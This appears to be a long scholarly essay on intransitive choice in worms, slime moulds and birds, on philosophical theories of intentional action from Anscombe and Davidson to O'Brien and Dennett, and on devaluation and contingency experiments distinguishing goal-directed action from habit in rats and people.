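A crowd of animals can produce a circle in the same way, which is a problem for researchers who count how many animals go to each option. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish and let them move towards chemicals near the edge. They compared 28 options, mostly different doses of seven attractive chemicals, in all 378 possible pairs. Among sets of three different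 chemicals, 243 had a statistically clear result, and only 3 per cent of these were fully circular.

In one robust circle, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. To check whether different worms simply had different rankings, the researchers retested the minority that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. If these worms had a stable preference for trimethylthiazole, they should have chosen it again, but most went to diacetyl.

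The circle seems to begin in the worms' sensory neurons. With a moderate amount of diacetyl in the background, worms avoided trimethylthiazole, which normally attracts them, but background trimethylthiazole did not make them avoid diacetyl. Mutants without the diacetyl receptor on one type of neuron were still attracted to trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was in the background.

### Adding a third option

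Animals may also change their preference between two options when a third becomes available. In another of Iwanir and colleagues' experiments, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl when the third option was a plain liquid. When the researchers replaced the liquid with trimethylthiazole, about twice as many worms went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol, although only about 10 per cent went to trimethylthiazole.

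Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, found a similar effect in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with many nuclei and no brain. They offered it foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which slime moulds avoid. Its choices between pairs were transitive, but its preferences changed when they added a third option, so a test that used only pairs would have missed the inconsistency. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes how starved slime moulds chose their favourite food much more often when a third food, which they liked less than the other two, was added.

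Shafir, Waite and Smith found in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* that a third option also affects the choices of these animals. Starlings appear more consistent. In *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, Bateson (2002) found no overall violation of transitivity and no case where adding an option made an existing one more popular, though the strength of the birds' preferences depended on what else was available. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik suggest in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that some apparent violations in starlings come from changes in the birds' own state. For example, a bird that has been feeding from a richer set of options may be less hungry when it chooses.

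Groups can choose more consistently than their members, though Condorcet's voters choose less consistently as a group. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* contrasts slime moulds with colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, whose choice of a new nest is in some situations unaffected by an inferior third option. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt found in 2011 that adding such an option shifted a lone ant's preference but not a whole colony's. The likely reason is that few ants in a colony visit more than one nest, so most never have to compare the options.

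### Can inconsistency be adaptive?

Natural selection may not eliminate intransitive choices, such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A. Wilson notes that Okasha treats intransitivity as one of six phenomena that seem to separate what is adaptive from what is rational. A simple rule that sometimes makes an animal pick the worse option may save enough time or effort to make up for it. But *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) argues that intransitive choices needn't be mistakes, because an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate can make them if options may soon disappear or better ones may return.

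Suppose a bird wants to eat as much as possible and can catch three kinds of prey. While it eats one, another may escape.

| Prey | Food value | Time to eat | Escapes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 3 | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Moth | 2 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Fly | 1 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

If the bird sees a beetle and a moth, it can eat only one before the other escapes, so it should take the beetle. If it sees a moth and a fly, it can again eat only one and should take the moth. But if it sees a fly and a beetle, it can eat the fly in two minutes and still catch the beetle, for a total of 4, whereas it would get only 3 if it took the beetle first. The bird should therefore choose the beetle over the moth, the moth over the fly, and the fly over the beetle.

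These choices are circular if we treat the options as individual prey, but consistent if we treat them as whole meals, because the bird always chooses the meal with more food. An observer may find choices inconsistent because her description of the options leaves out something that matters to the chooser, as in the case of Sen's polite dinner guest.

Waite explored a related explanation for the jays, in which an animal can't avoid making errors and expects to face the same choice again. In his model, even the weakest form of transitivity could fail, but only when the animal was very prone to error. He didn't claim that the jays' choices were in fact adaptive.

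It is less clear that the worms gain anything from their circular choices between smells. Iwanir and colleagues acknowledge that the concentrations they used may not be typical of the worms' natural surroundings. The interference between the two chemicals may therefore be a usually harmless side effect of how the neuron works.

### Consistency and mental sophistication

Comparisons among humans suggest that mental abilities affect consistency. In *GARP for Kids*, economists asked children and students to choose between bundles of snacks and drinks. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds never violated GARP, compared with roughly 60 per cent of the eleven-year-olds and a similar share of the students. Katzen and colleagues cite a study that used Afriat's index to measure deficits in consistency in people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe.

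Comparisons between species don't follow this pattern. Worms' average choices passed a test that many seven-year-olds would fail, though the worms' test was easier and no worm had to take all of it. Slime moulds passed a test of transitivity, whereas the students Tversky selected apparently failed one. We can't rank species by these results, because the experimenters used different options and conditions. Even the same species can do well on one test and badly on another, as *C. elegans* did with foods and smells.

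Simple organisms may easily choose consistently when a single mechanism combines everything that affects their choice. Katzen and colleagues explain the worms' feeding by their tendency to bend their heads further towards the side where an attractive chemical is getting stronger. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* reports that worms also avoid food that is hard to eat, as economic models predict, and suggests that they do so by leaving different foods at different rates. Neither mechanism requires the worm to compare the options mentally. Tversky's students, however, could consider the prize and the chance of winning it separately. This may have made them less consistent, because they could give priority to the prize in one choice and to the chance of winning in another.

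Katzen and colleagues therefore distinguish "technical rationality", which is consistency of choice, from "psychological rationality", which involves logical reasoning, and say that neither requires the other. Kagel and Battalio took a similar view of their rats and pigeons. They thought we could tell animals that calculate from those that only behave as if they do if we found a prediction that holds for one group but not the other, but in 1980 they knew of no attempt to do this.

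## What does acting intentionally require?

A pigeon may distribute its pecks among options as consistently as a careful shopper spends money, but to call its pecking intentional is to make a claim about why it pecks. Philosophers have studied such claims mainly in humans, who can say why they are doing something.

### One event, several descriptions

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies when it is used to ask for a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the agent can truthfully say "I didn't know I was doing that", or if his leg jerked as he was falling asleep. "For no particular reason" is a proper answer, because it allows that there might have been a reason.

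Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps poisoned water into the supply of a house. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, he can say that he is pumping water. If we keep asking why, he can say that he is filling the tank, and then that he is poisoning the people who live there. Each answer redescribes what he is doing and gives his intention in doing it. On Anscombe's view, he performs a single action, which is intentional under all four descriptions. If the pump squeaks and he hasn't noticed, he is also making it squeak, but not intentionally.

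He might instead be a workman who knows about the poison but says he doesn't care and is only doing his job. This answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so by Anscombe's test he isn't poisoning them intentionally, though he knows he is doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is a case for treating side effects that an agent foresees but doesn't intend as neither intentional nor unintentional.

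Davidson points out in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) that a reason explains an action only under some of its descriptions. If I flip a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar, my wanting to turn on the light explains why I flipped the switch, but it isn't a reason for alerting the burglar.

For both Anscombe and Davidson, then, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. A woman who puts salt in her tea, thinking it is sugar, has acted, because she intentionally put in a spoonful of what was in the bowl. If someone knocks her elbow and the salt falls in, the event isn't intentional under any description, so it isn't her action. Alvin Goldman, by contrast, held that flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are separate actions, the first of which generates the second. But he agreed that every action is, or comes from, something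 the agent does intentionally.

### The practical syllogism

Both philosophers at first identified acting intentionally with acting for a reason, and both set out the reason as a practical syllogism, the two-premise form that we applied to the rat. For someone turning on a light, the syllogism might be "Some light in here would be good; flipping the switch would provide it; so I'll flip the switch."

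For Anscombe, this reasoning starts from something the agent wants, which lies at some distance from the action, and ends in the action that would bring it about. She insisted that it isn't a proof that one ought to flip the switch. She also thought it absurd to set out such reasoning in full as a record of what goes through someone's mind, since most people turn on lights without thinking about it. The syllogism shows the same order among descriptions that we find by repeatedly asking the pumping man why.

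For Davidson, the syllogism shows only that there was *something* to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. A man may have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint and never believe, even when he gives in, that it is worth doing. Davidson originally thought that the conclusion followed deductively from the premises, but he gave this up when he considered weakness of will, in which people intentionally do what they judge to be worse. If a drink is both pleasant and unhealthy, one deduction would prove that it is desirable and another that it isn't. An intentional agent can have good reasons both for and against an action, and can act on the weaker ones.

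### Reasons as causes

Anscombe denied that a motive is a cause. Many philosophers of the time went further and thought that reasons couldn't cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gives a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn this consensus, with a 1963 paper.

Davidson's main argument starts from the difference between having a reason to do something and doing it because of that reason. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, believes that exercise would help, and exercises. But perhaps he goes to the gym only to see a friend, and would go just as often if he were thin. Then his wish to lose weight isn't why he exercises. Davidson argued that we can explain the difference if the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action, and that his opponents had no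 satisfactory alternative.

The resulting causal theory has several parts, which we can illustrate with a man who does exercise to lose weight:

1. He has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, in this case those that would reduce his weight. Davidson called this a "pro attitude", and it may be a desire, a moral principle or a passing whim.
2. He believes that what he is doing is an action of that kind.
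3. Together, the attitude and the belief make exercising reasonable from his point of view.
4. They also cause him to exercise.
5. They cause it in the right way.

Davidson's opponents objected that beliefs and desires are states, whereas causes are events. Davidson replied that we often name a state as a cause, as when we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, and that an event usually triggers the state's effect. For example, a driver who wants to signal before turning raises his arm when he notices the turn coming up.

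They also argued that a desire to turn on the light can't cause someone to turn it on, because the desire and the action are logically connected, while causes and effects must be logically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives sunburn as a counterexample. A burn counts as sunburn only if overexposure to the sun produced it, yet the sun still causes it.

Another objection was that causes require laws, and we know of no strict laws that connect reasons with actions. But we can see that a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows will break which windows. For Davidson, a causal claim implies that some law covers the case, but that law may be stated in terms of physics or neurology rather than reasons.

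The causal theory also allows people to be wrong about their own reasons. In one of Davidson's examples, someone poisons Charles and believes he is doing it to save Charles pain. He also wants Charles out of the way, and this less flattering motive may be what caused him to act.

### In the right way

The last condition in the list is there because of a case Davidson described in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to rid himself of the weight and danger by loosening his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire to be rid of the weight and his belief that loosening his grip would achieve this led to exactly the movement they made reasonable. But he didn't let go intentionally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he performed no action at all.

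Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. In another case, from Roderick Chisholm, a man sets out to kill his uncle for the inheritance. On the way he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew does act, since he drives the car intentionally, but he doesn't kill his uncle intentionally. The usual solution is to require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned, and the nephew's plan didn't include an accident.

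The climber's case is harder, because what goes wrong lies between his mind and his hand. There are several proposals:

- *No intermediate steps.* Myles Brand and Alfred Mele required the intention to be the proximal cause of what follows, so that no attack of nerves can come between them. But something always comes between an intention and a moving hand, if only signals to the muscles. The proposal works best if the action begins with those signals and not with the movement of the hand.
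- *Sensitivity.* Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop required that a different intention would have led to a correspondingly different movement. If the climber had intended to loosen only his left hand, his nerves might still have loosened both. But imagine a neurologist who reads my intentions and stimulates my muscles to match. My movements would then be sensitive to my intentions, yet it is unclear whether they would be mine or hers.
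- *Content.* Markus Schlosser proposed that the state must cause the movement in virtue of its content, or what it represents. This needs careful handling, because the climber's intention unnerves him precisely because of what he intends. Its content must explain why his hand opens as a way of letting go, and not just why he is upset.
- *Attention.* Wayne Wu thinks that an intention normally directs attention to whatever is relevant to the action, such as the hand and the rope, and that deviant chains disrupt this link.

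None of these has become standard. Goldman thought it was for scientists to discover what the right way is. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell it out without relying on the notion of intention, and concluded that the causal theory gives only necessary conditions for intentional action. Still, the difficulty shows that a suitable belief and desire must control how a movement goes as well as set it off, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by guidance.

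### Intention as commitment

In his 1963 paper, Davidson denied that an intention is a state of mind. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, the phrase about his intention only redescribes his going to church in terms of his reasons. This account works only when there is an action to redescribe, and there is none if James intends on Saturday to go to church but dies in the night or changes his mind. Davidson later admitted that he had been wrong to think intending would be simple, and that it was the hardest of the notions he was dealing with.

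Michael Bratman made such future-directed intentions central to his account. He argued that once the person torn between Norway and her book intends to go to Norway, this commitment affects her thinking in ways that a desire, however strong, does not.

She now has to work out how to get there, because an intention is defective if she never takes the steps needed to carry it out. She can also rule out other plans, such as teaching a summer course in August, without comparing their merits again. It would be irrational for her to intend to take two incompatible holidays, though not to want both. The intention is also fairly stable. She doesn't reconsider it every morning, although she would if war broke out or she lost her job.

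Her intention to go to Norway is more than a strong desire to go plus a belief that she will, because she could have both before deciding. She may know from experience that she always gives in to her desire to see fjords, and so expect to go. But this is a prediction about herself and doesn't settle what to do, so she can still be deliberating about whether to stay at home.

Even if intentions are distinct from beliefs and desires, it isn't clear that every intentional action requires a commitment to future action. Somebody who picks up an apple because it looks good may have no plan beyond the next few seconds. If intentional agents must be able to commit themselves to future actions, they must be able to represent the future and stick to their decisions. Far more creatures might qualify if an intentional agent only needs a state that starts and guides its present movement.

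### O'Brien's conditions

Theories of intentional action don't directly specify what sort of thing can be an intentional agent. O'Brien (2019) approaches this question in *Intentional agency* by adding one condition at a time.

She starts with *purposefulness*. An intentional agent must be able to produce behaviour that follows a course, so that some events count as parts of it and others as interruptions. This excludes things that only move at random. The agent needn't always have a purpose in mind, since people whistle while they work without meaning to achieve anything by it.

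The agent must also have *intentional states*, which represent things beyond themselves, and these states must help to generate, guide and explain its behaviour. This requirement excludes things whose behaviour is directed but doesn't depend on any representation. How much it excludes depends on what counts as representing. Some philosophers think a state represents something if it carries information about it by varying reliably with it. On that view, the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature, because it bends as the temperature changes.

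O'Brien imagines a bee whose inner states register nearby nectar and send it flying there, so we can grant that it meets the conditions so far. This bee keeps trying to fly to the nectar even when an impassable barrier stands in the way. It fails her next condition, *flexibility*, which requires the capacity to adjust to obstacles in a way that helps the agent succeed. A person acting compulsively may be just as repetitive, but she still meets the condition because she has this capacity even when she isn't using it.

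To become flexible, the bee would need *rational revision*, the ability to update its information when it learns something new. The bee might register "nectar ahead" and then "barrier ahead" without using either to interpret the other. Revision requires it to connect the two and stop treating the nectar as reachable. This condition excludes creatures that pick up a lot of information but can't organise it this way.

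The imaginary bee also lacks *desire*. Registering the nectar triggers flight directly, so the bee has no separate state that represents getting the nectar as something to bring about. If it had one, information that the nectar is out of reach could suppress its motivation and end its useless attempts. Requiring desire excludes anything that runs entirely on triggers, however elaborate.

A bee might have desires even though its biology and present surroundings fix everything it does. Evolution would have given it the desires, and its surroundings would switch them on or off. O'Brien thinks that such a creature would be more like a "site" of causal processes than a source of them. She therefore requires some *causal independence*, including a capacity to suppress a built-in desire without inputs from the immediate environment determining that suppression.

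But independence can come from chance. O'Brien imagines a computer with belief-like and desire-like states in which a piece of information has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire that its designer gave it. The designer doesn't determine what the computer does on a particular occasion, but a random process inside the computer hardly amounts to self-control. Her final condition in this series, *control by the agent*, excludes systems whose parts produce purposeful behaviour while the system itself controls nothing.

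The conditions up to desire show fairly clearly what intentional agency requires psychologically. An intentional agent must represent how things are, revise these representations, represent how things could be, and use both kinds of state together to guide its actions. Okasha's definition also mentions intentions. Independence and control concern how the states work and whose they are, so they don't obviously add another kind of mental state.

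O'Brien excludes the bee partly because she thinks there would be few interesting things to say about all the members of a category that included both insects and adult humans. This is a good reason for someone interested in autonomy and responsibility, though a biologist who wants to know where desire first appears could reasonably stop earlier in the list. O'Brien also tentatively suggests that there must be something it is like to be the agent, and that how things feel to it must help to guide its actions. She admits that there may be intentional agents with no experiences, so this suggestion is much less secure than the requirement of representation.

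### Must the reasons be conscious?

Even a conscious agent needn't be aware of its reasons each time it acts. Davidson gave the example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. He thought that for her to act intentionally, it was enough that she would have reasoned from her attitudes to adding the spice if she had been aware of them.

Some philosophers argue that much human action involves no representation of goals. In their view, a driver changing gear and a jazz musician improvising respond directly to the situation, and accounting for every movement would take an implausible number of detailed beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the causal theory reply that stored motor routines can handle the detail while longer-term intentions determine when to use them. The driver changes gear without thinking, but she is driving to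 Leeds because she wants to visit her sister. This reply seems right for most skilled human action, but it doesn't apply to a creature that has motor routines and lacks longer-term intentions.

Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s appeared to raise a more basic problem. He asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge, and found that a brain signal associated with such movements began about 350 milliseconds before the conscious urge. Libet concluded that we don't consciously initiate our movements. This is a problem for the causal theory only if the states that cause an action must be conscious from the start. The result also may not generalise far, because Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas someone who brakes at a red light has a reason to brake then. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that random fluctuations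 in brain activity determine the timing when people have no such reason, and successfully tested a model based on this idea.

### Does the agent disappear?

Some philosophers have complained that the causal theory, in which a belief and a desire cause a movement, leaves nothing for the agent to do. A. I. Melden wrote that a person in whom such events occur would be their "helpless victim". Davidson replied that a cause doesn't need an agent. If my reasons cause my action, it doesn't follow that someone else made me do it or that I caused it by a further action.

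David Velleman put the objection more forcefully in 1992. He imagined meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him to sharper and sharper replies until they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had already led him to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution made his replies so hurtful. His attitudes caused his words, perhaps even in a way that was sensitive to the content of those attitudes, but he may feel that his resentment was speaking and not he himself. Velleman concluded that the causal theory describes defective actions at best and leaves out the agent's participation in human action "par excellence".

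One response is that the agent, as a persisting thing, directly causes the action, and that this causation can't be reduced to events in the agent. Velleman rejected this and looked instead for an attitude that an agent could never disown, and that could therefore play the agent's part among the other attitudes. His candidate was the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When someone weighs his motives, this desire adds its force to the one that wins, and that is what it is for the agent to take a side.

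Mele thinks Velleman was wrong to look for a desire that plays the role of an agent. Agents deliberate, decide and act, and a desire does none of these, so it can play that role only metaphorically. On Mele's view, the agent in a human action is just the human being. The man who quarrels with his friend takes part in the quarrel, though without fully understanding what he is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mele would rather call this the problem of the "shrinking" agent.

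Mele's reply seems convincing as a defence of the causal theory of *intentional* action. A person can insult a friend intentionally without endorsing the resentment behind it, and we may still ask for an apology. Velleman's example still gives us good reason to distinguish intentional action from self-governed action. Bratman agrees that the causal theory doesn't explain self-governed action, and adds policies about which desires to treat as reasons. Mele's reply helps less with O'Brien's computer. We can identify a human agent with the human being because we already take human beings to be capable of acting, but it is still an open question whether the computer controls what it does or only contains states that do.

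### Belief without language

The causal theory covers only creatures that have beliefs and desires, and Davidson thought that only creatures with language have them. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he discussed a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up at the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

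Davidson asked exactly what the dog is supposed to believe. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and the one the cat climbed last time. We could find out whether a person believes that the cat is in the oldest tree, but there seems to be no way to find out whether the dog does. Davidson also thought that nobody can believe something about a tree without many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and can burn. It is hard to see how a creature without language could show that it has all these beliefs.

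These points make it difficult to say what a dog believes, but they don't show that it has no beliefs. Davidson's main argument was meant to show that. He claimed that to have a belief, one must understand that beliefs can be false. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find none, I am surprised, and he thought surprise involves noticing the contrast between what I believed and what is true. He then suggested that a creature could acquire this idea of objective truth, independent of its own beliefs, only by communicating with others about a shared world.

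Both steps are open to question. A creature might expect a coin, fail to find one and search elsewhere without thinking about its own beliefs. That would be a simple case of what O'Brien calls rational revision. Davidson could answer that this is only a change of state and not surprise in his sense, but then we need a further reason to think that belief requires that kind of surprise. Infants also pose a problem for his view. If a child has no beliefs before it has language, we can't explain how it learns its first words by appealing to its beliefs about what its parents are pointing at.

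In 1997, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff proposed instead that we may ascribe representational states to an animal if they best explain its behaviour. Uncertainty about exactly what the dog believes is then no worse than other uncertainties in science, and we can reduce it by experiment. This policy seems better to me because it lets evidence count for or against ascribing such states. It requires care, because a drive may sometimes explain the behaviour equally well.

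### Is successful prediction enough?

Dennett's answer would make these questions easier to settle. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its circuitry, or from what it was built to do, but it is usually quicker to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. We work out what beliefs and desires a system ought to have, given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act rationally on them. On his view, having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

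This is more than a convenient way of talking, as Dennett tried to show with a story about Martians who can predict everything we do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order shares and predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone. But unless they see that he could have placed the same order with different movements, by writing a letter, for instance, they miss a real pattern in human affairs that we see when we describe him as wanting to buy the shares.

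Defenders of the causal theory have a reason to be realists about inner states instead, since beliefs and desires can't cause a movement in the right way unless something in the agent does the causing. If the cleaning robot that looks up every move in a table makes the same moves as the one that plans its route with a model and a stored goal, the intentional stance predicts both equally well. A realist can say that only the planning robot has anything like a desire for clean rooms. A follower of Dennett may reply that a table covering every situation a robot might face would be impossible to build, so in practice successful prediction is a good sign of suitable inner organisation. That may be so, but a realist can accept that successful prediction is evidence of beliefs and desires without accepting that it is all there is to having them.

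The wish to spare Charles pain and the wish to be rid of him both predict the poisoning, so predicting that act alone can't tell us which was the poisoner's reason. Dennett could ask what the poisoner would have done if a doctor had offered to relieve the pain. If he would have poisoned Charles anyway, the wish to spare Charles pain probably wasn't his reason. The realist will accept this test too, but will add that its result depends on which mental state caused him to act. On both views, we learn most about an agent's reasons by removing one and seeing whether the behaviour continues.

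## Which animals and groups act intentionally?

Psychologists can't ask a rat why it presses a lever, so they have to find out by experiment. In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson said such an experiment would have to show that the action depends on the animal's belief that it brings about a certain outcome and on the animal's desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a paper on goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), a reply to critics, Heyes and Dickinson restated their view that we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments support that explanation.

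The main rival explanation is habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers pressing without any representation of the pellets.

### Changing what the action does

To test for the belief, experimenters change the connection between the action and the food. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 5 per cent of the seconds in which it presses, and never gets one otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets, which arrive in 5 per cent of the seconds in which the rat doesn't press. Psychologists describe the change by the difference

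ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

which falls from 0.05 to 0. Food still follows pressing as often as before, so a simple habit should survive, but a rat that keeps track of what pressing achieves has no reason to go on. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals do become less likely to perform the action after such *contingency degradation*.

The free pellets might just make the rat less hungry, or keep it busy at the food tray. Experimenters can check this by training a rat to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water, then giving it free pellets. If the rat is only less hungry or distracted, it should do both less. In 1998 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found that rats mainly cut back on the action that earned the same food they were getting for free.

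In a harsher test, the action cancels the reward. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus meant food was coming, and had started pecking at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, so the food returned, and then it started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that approaching the food works, because it sometimes gets the food. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the pigeon's pecking recovered after trials on which it got food by *not* pecking. If the pigeon had a belief about the effects of pecking, those trials should have weakened that belief. The stimulus seems to have attracted the bird whenever it signalled food, regardless of what effect pecking had.

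### Poisoning the food

Experimenters test for the desire by making the food unattractive while leaving the connection unchanged. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food and also received another type that didn't depend on pressing. They received the two foods on separate days in the first experiment, and in strict alternation within each session in the second.

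The researchers then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The experimental group developed an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group to the free food. The rats could then press the lever again, but no food arrived. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

The control group matters because illness might make any rat sluggish or wary of the cage. Both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. Withholding the food during the test also matters, because a rat with only a habit could otherwise have learned to press less from eating the nauseating pellets.

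No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it already found disgusting, so the rats in the experimental group seem to have combined two things they learned at different times, that pressing brings this food and that this food is disgusting. This is close to the practical reasoning that Davidson and Anscombe described. But the aversion didn't completely stop the rats from pressing, and Dickinson suspected that the remaining presses were habitual. If so, a rat can press the same lever partly for a reason and partly from habit.

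### Finding out what is worth wanting

A rat doesn't automatically stop working for something that has made it ill. Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water in a single session and then made them ill once. When the rats could later press the lever again, but without reward, only those that had tasted the sugar water since their illness pressed less.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, compare two explanations of how illness puts rats off pressing for sugar water. On the first, the sugar water becomes a warning of illness, so one bout of illness should have been enough to put the rats off. On the second, which Balleine and Dickinson favour, illness changes how the sugar water will taste, and the rat discovers this only by tasting it, which they call *incentive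 learning*. Similarly, someone who was ill after eating oysters may order them again and realise only at the first mouthful that she can't stand them.

Hunger works similarly. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment in which Balleine (1992) trained well-fed rats to press a lever for unfamiliar foods and then tested some of them when they were hungry. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. This counts against Sterelny's suggestion that a drive might explain the pressing, because a drive that simply made hungry rats more active should have had an immediate effect. The result is easier to explain if the rats' pressing depends on how valuable they have found the food to be.

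A test for intentional action can easily give the wrong answer. Heyes and Dickinson note that a researcher might make hungry rats thirsty instead, see no change in how much they work for sugar water, and conclude that their behaviour isn't intentional. But the rats may only have needed a chance to try the sugar water while thirsty. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

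Even a positive result needs careful interpretation. Robert Rescorla reported in the 1990s that rats worked less for a food after a single illness, without tasting it again. His results may differ from Balleine and Dickinson's because of the apparatus. Balleine and Dickinson's rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward, while Rescorla's had no panel, so their action came immediately before the food.

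Balleine and colleagues tested this explanation with sixteen thirsty rats, which had to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get a drink. After one session with sugar water, the researchers injected half of the rats immediately and the other half six hours later, too late to produce an aversion. The next day, in a test without reward, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

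Balleine and colleagues conclude that the value a rat has learned from experience controls the earlier action, while a more direct process, like the one that attracted the pigeon to the stimulus, influences the action next to the reward. So a rat that stops doing something when the reward loses value may not meet the desire criterion.

### When practice makes a habit

In 1982 Adams found that rats with enough practice at pressing a lever for food kept pressing even after the food had lost its value. After 100 rewarded presses, rats still pressed less if the food had since made them ill, but after 500 they pressed much as before. These rats kept pressing the lever that used to produce the food even though they would refuse the food if offered it.

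Dickinson's explanation is that a well-practised rat presses at such a high and steady rate that it rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press. It then has little information about P(food | no press), and may lose track of whether pressing affects its chance of getting food.

If this is right, we have to ask about particular actions as well as particular animals. A rat may press a lever intentionally in its first week and from habit in its fifth. O'Brien's flexibility condition allows for this, because it requires only a capacity that the animal needn't always use.

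People surely have habits, but researchers have found it surprisingly hard to create them in a laboratory. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat as much as they wanted of one. Those who trained for three days were more likely to keep working for that snack than those who trained for one day. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to find this effect of longer training.

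In one of their experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to prevent mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student that it would receive no more shocks, and recorded whether the student still pressed the pedal for that side. Longer training didn't make these pointless presses more common. It also made no difference in a version with loud noises, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat the snack experiment.

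Four laboratories later ran a joint preregistered study and again found no statistical evidence that more training produces stronger habits in people. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans, which seems to overstate the human evidence.

Perhaps people form habits in these experiments but can override them when they are paying attention. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022) gave half of their participants something extra to hold in mind during the test. These participants more often responded to cues for outcomes that were no longer worth having. But some apparent habits may not be habits. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test that earlier researchers had used to detect habits, and found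 that people knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have controlled their behaviour.

Practice doesn't always produce habits in rats either. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), the rats' food depended on how many times they pressed a lever. After long training, they were still sensitive to the food's value, and their sensitivity appeared to have grown. This fits Dickinson's explanation fairly well, because a rat that gets more food by pressing faster keeps getting evidence that pressing produces food.

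### Beliefs and desires, or a model of outcomes?

Two simple programs can show what the devaluation test detects. One stores a single number for each action, and its number for pressing is 1 because pressing has been rewarded. The other stores separately that pressing brings a pellet and that a pellet is worth 1. If the value of a pellet falls to −1, the second program can immediately calculate that pressing is no longer worthwhile. The first program has to press and receive bad pellets until its number falls.

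Researchers call the first kind of learning *model-free* and the second *model-based*. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* says that these terms cause a good deal of confusion and that no coherent theory explains how the two systems interact. A rat that passes the test seems to have something like the second program's model. It is much less clear that having such a model amounts to having beliefs and desires.

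The case for saying that the rat acts intentionally is that its information about pressing can be wrong, changes with the evidence, and affects behaviour in combination with the value of the food. These are most of the things we expect of a belief and a desire. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* accepts that such behaviour can be called intentional. Saying that the rat has only formed associations doesn't settle the matter. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that associative accounts can capture the psychology of belief and desire. If so, associations may be how the rat's brain produces beliefs and desires.

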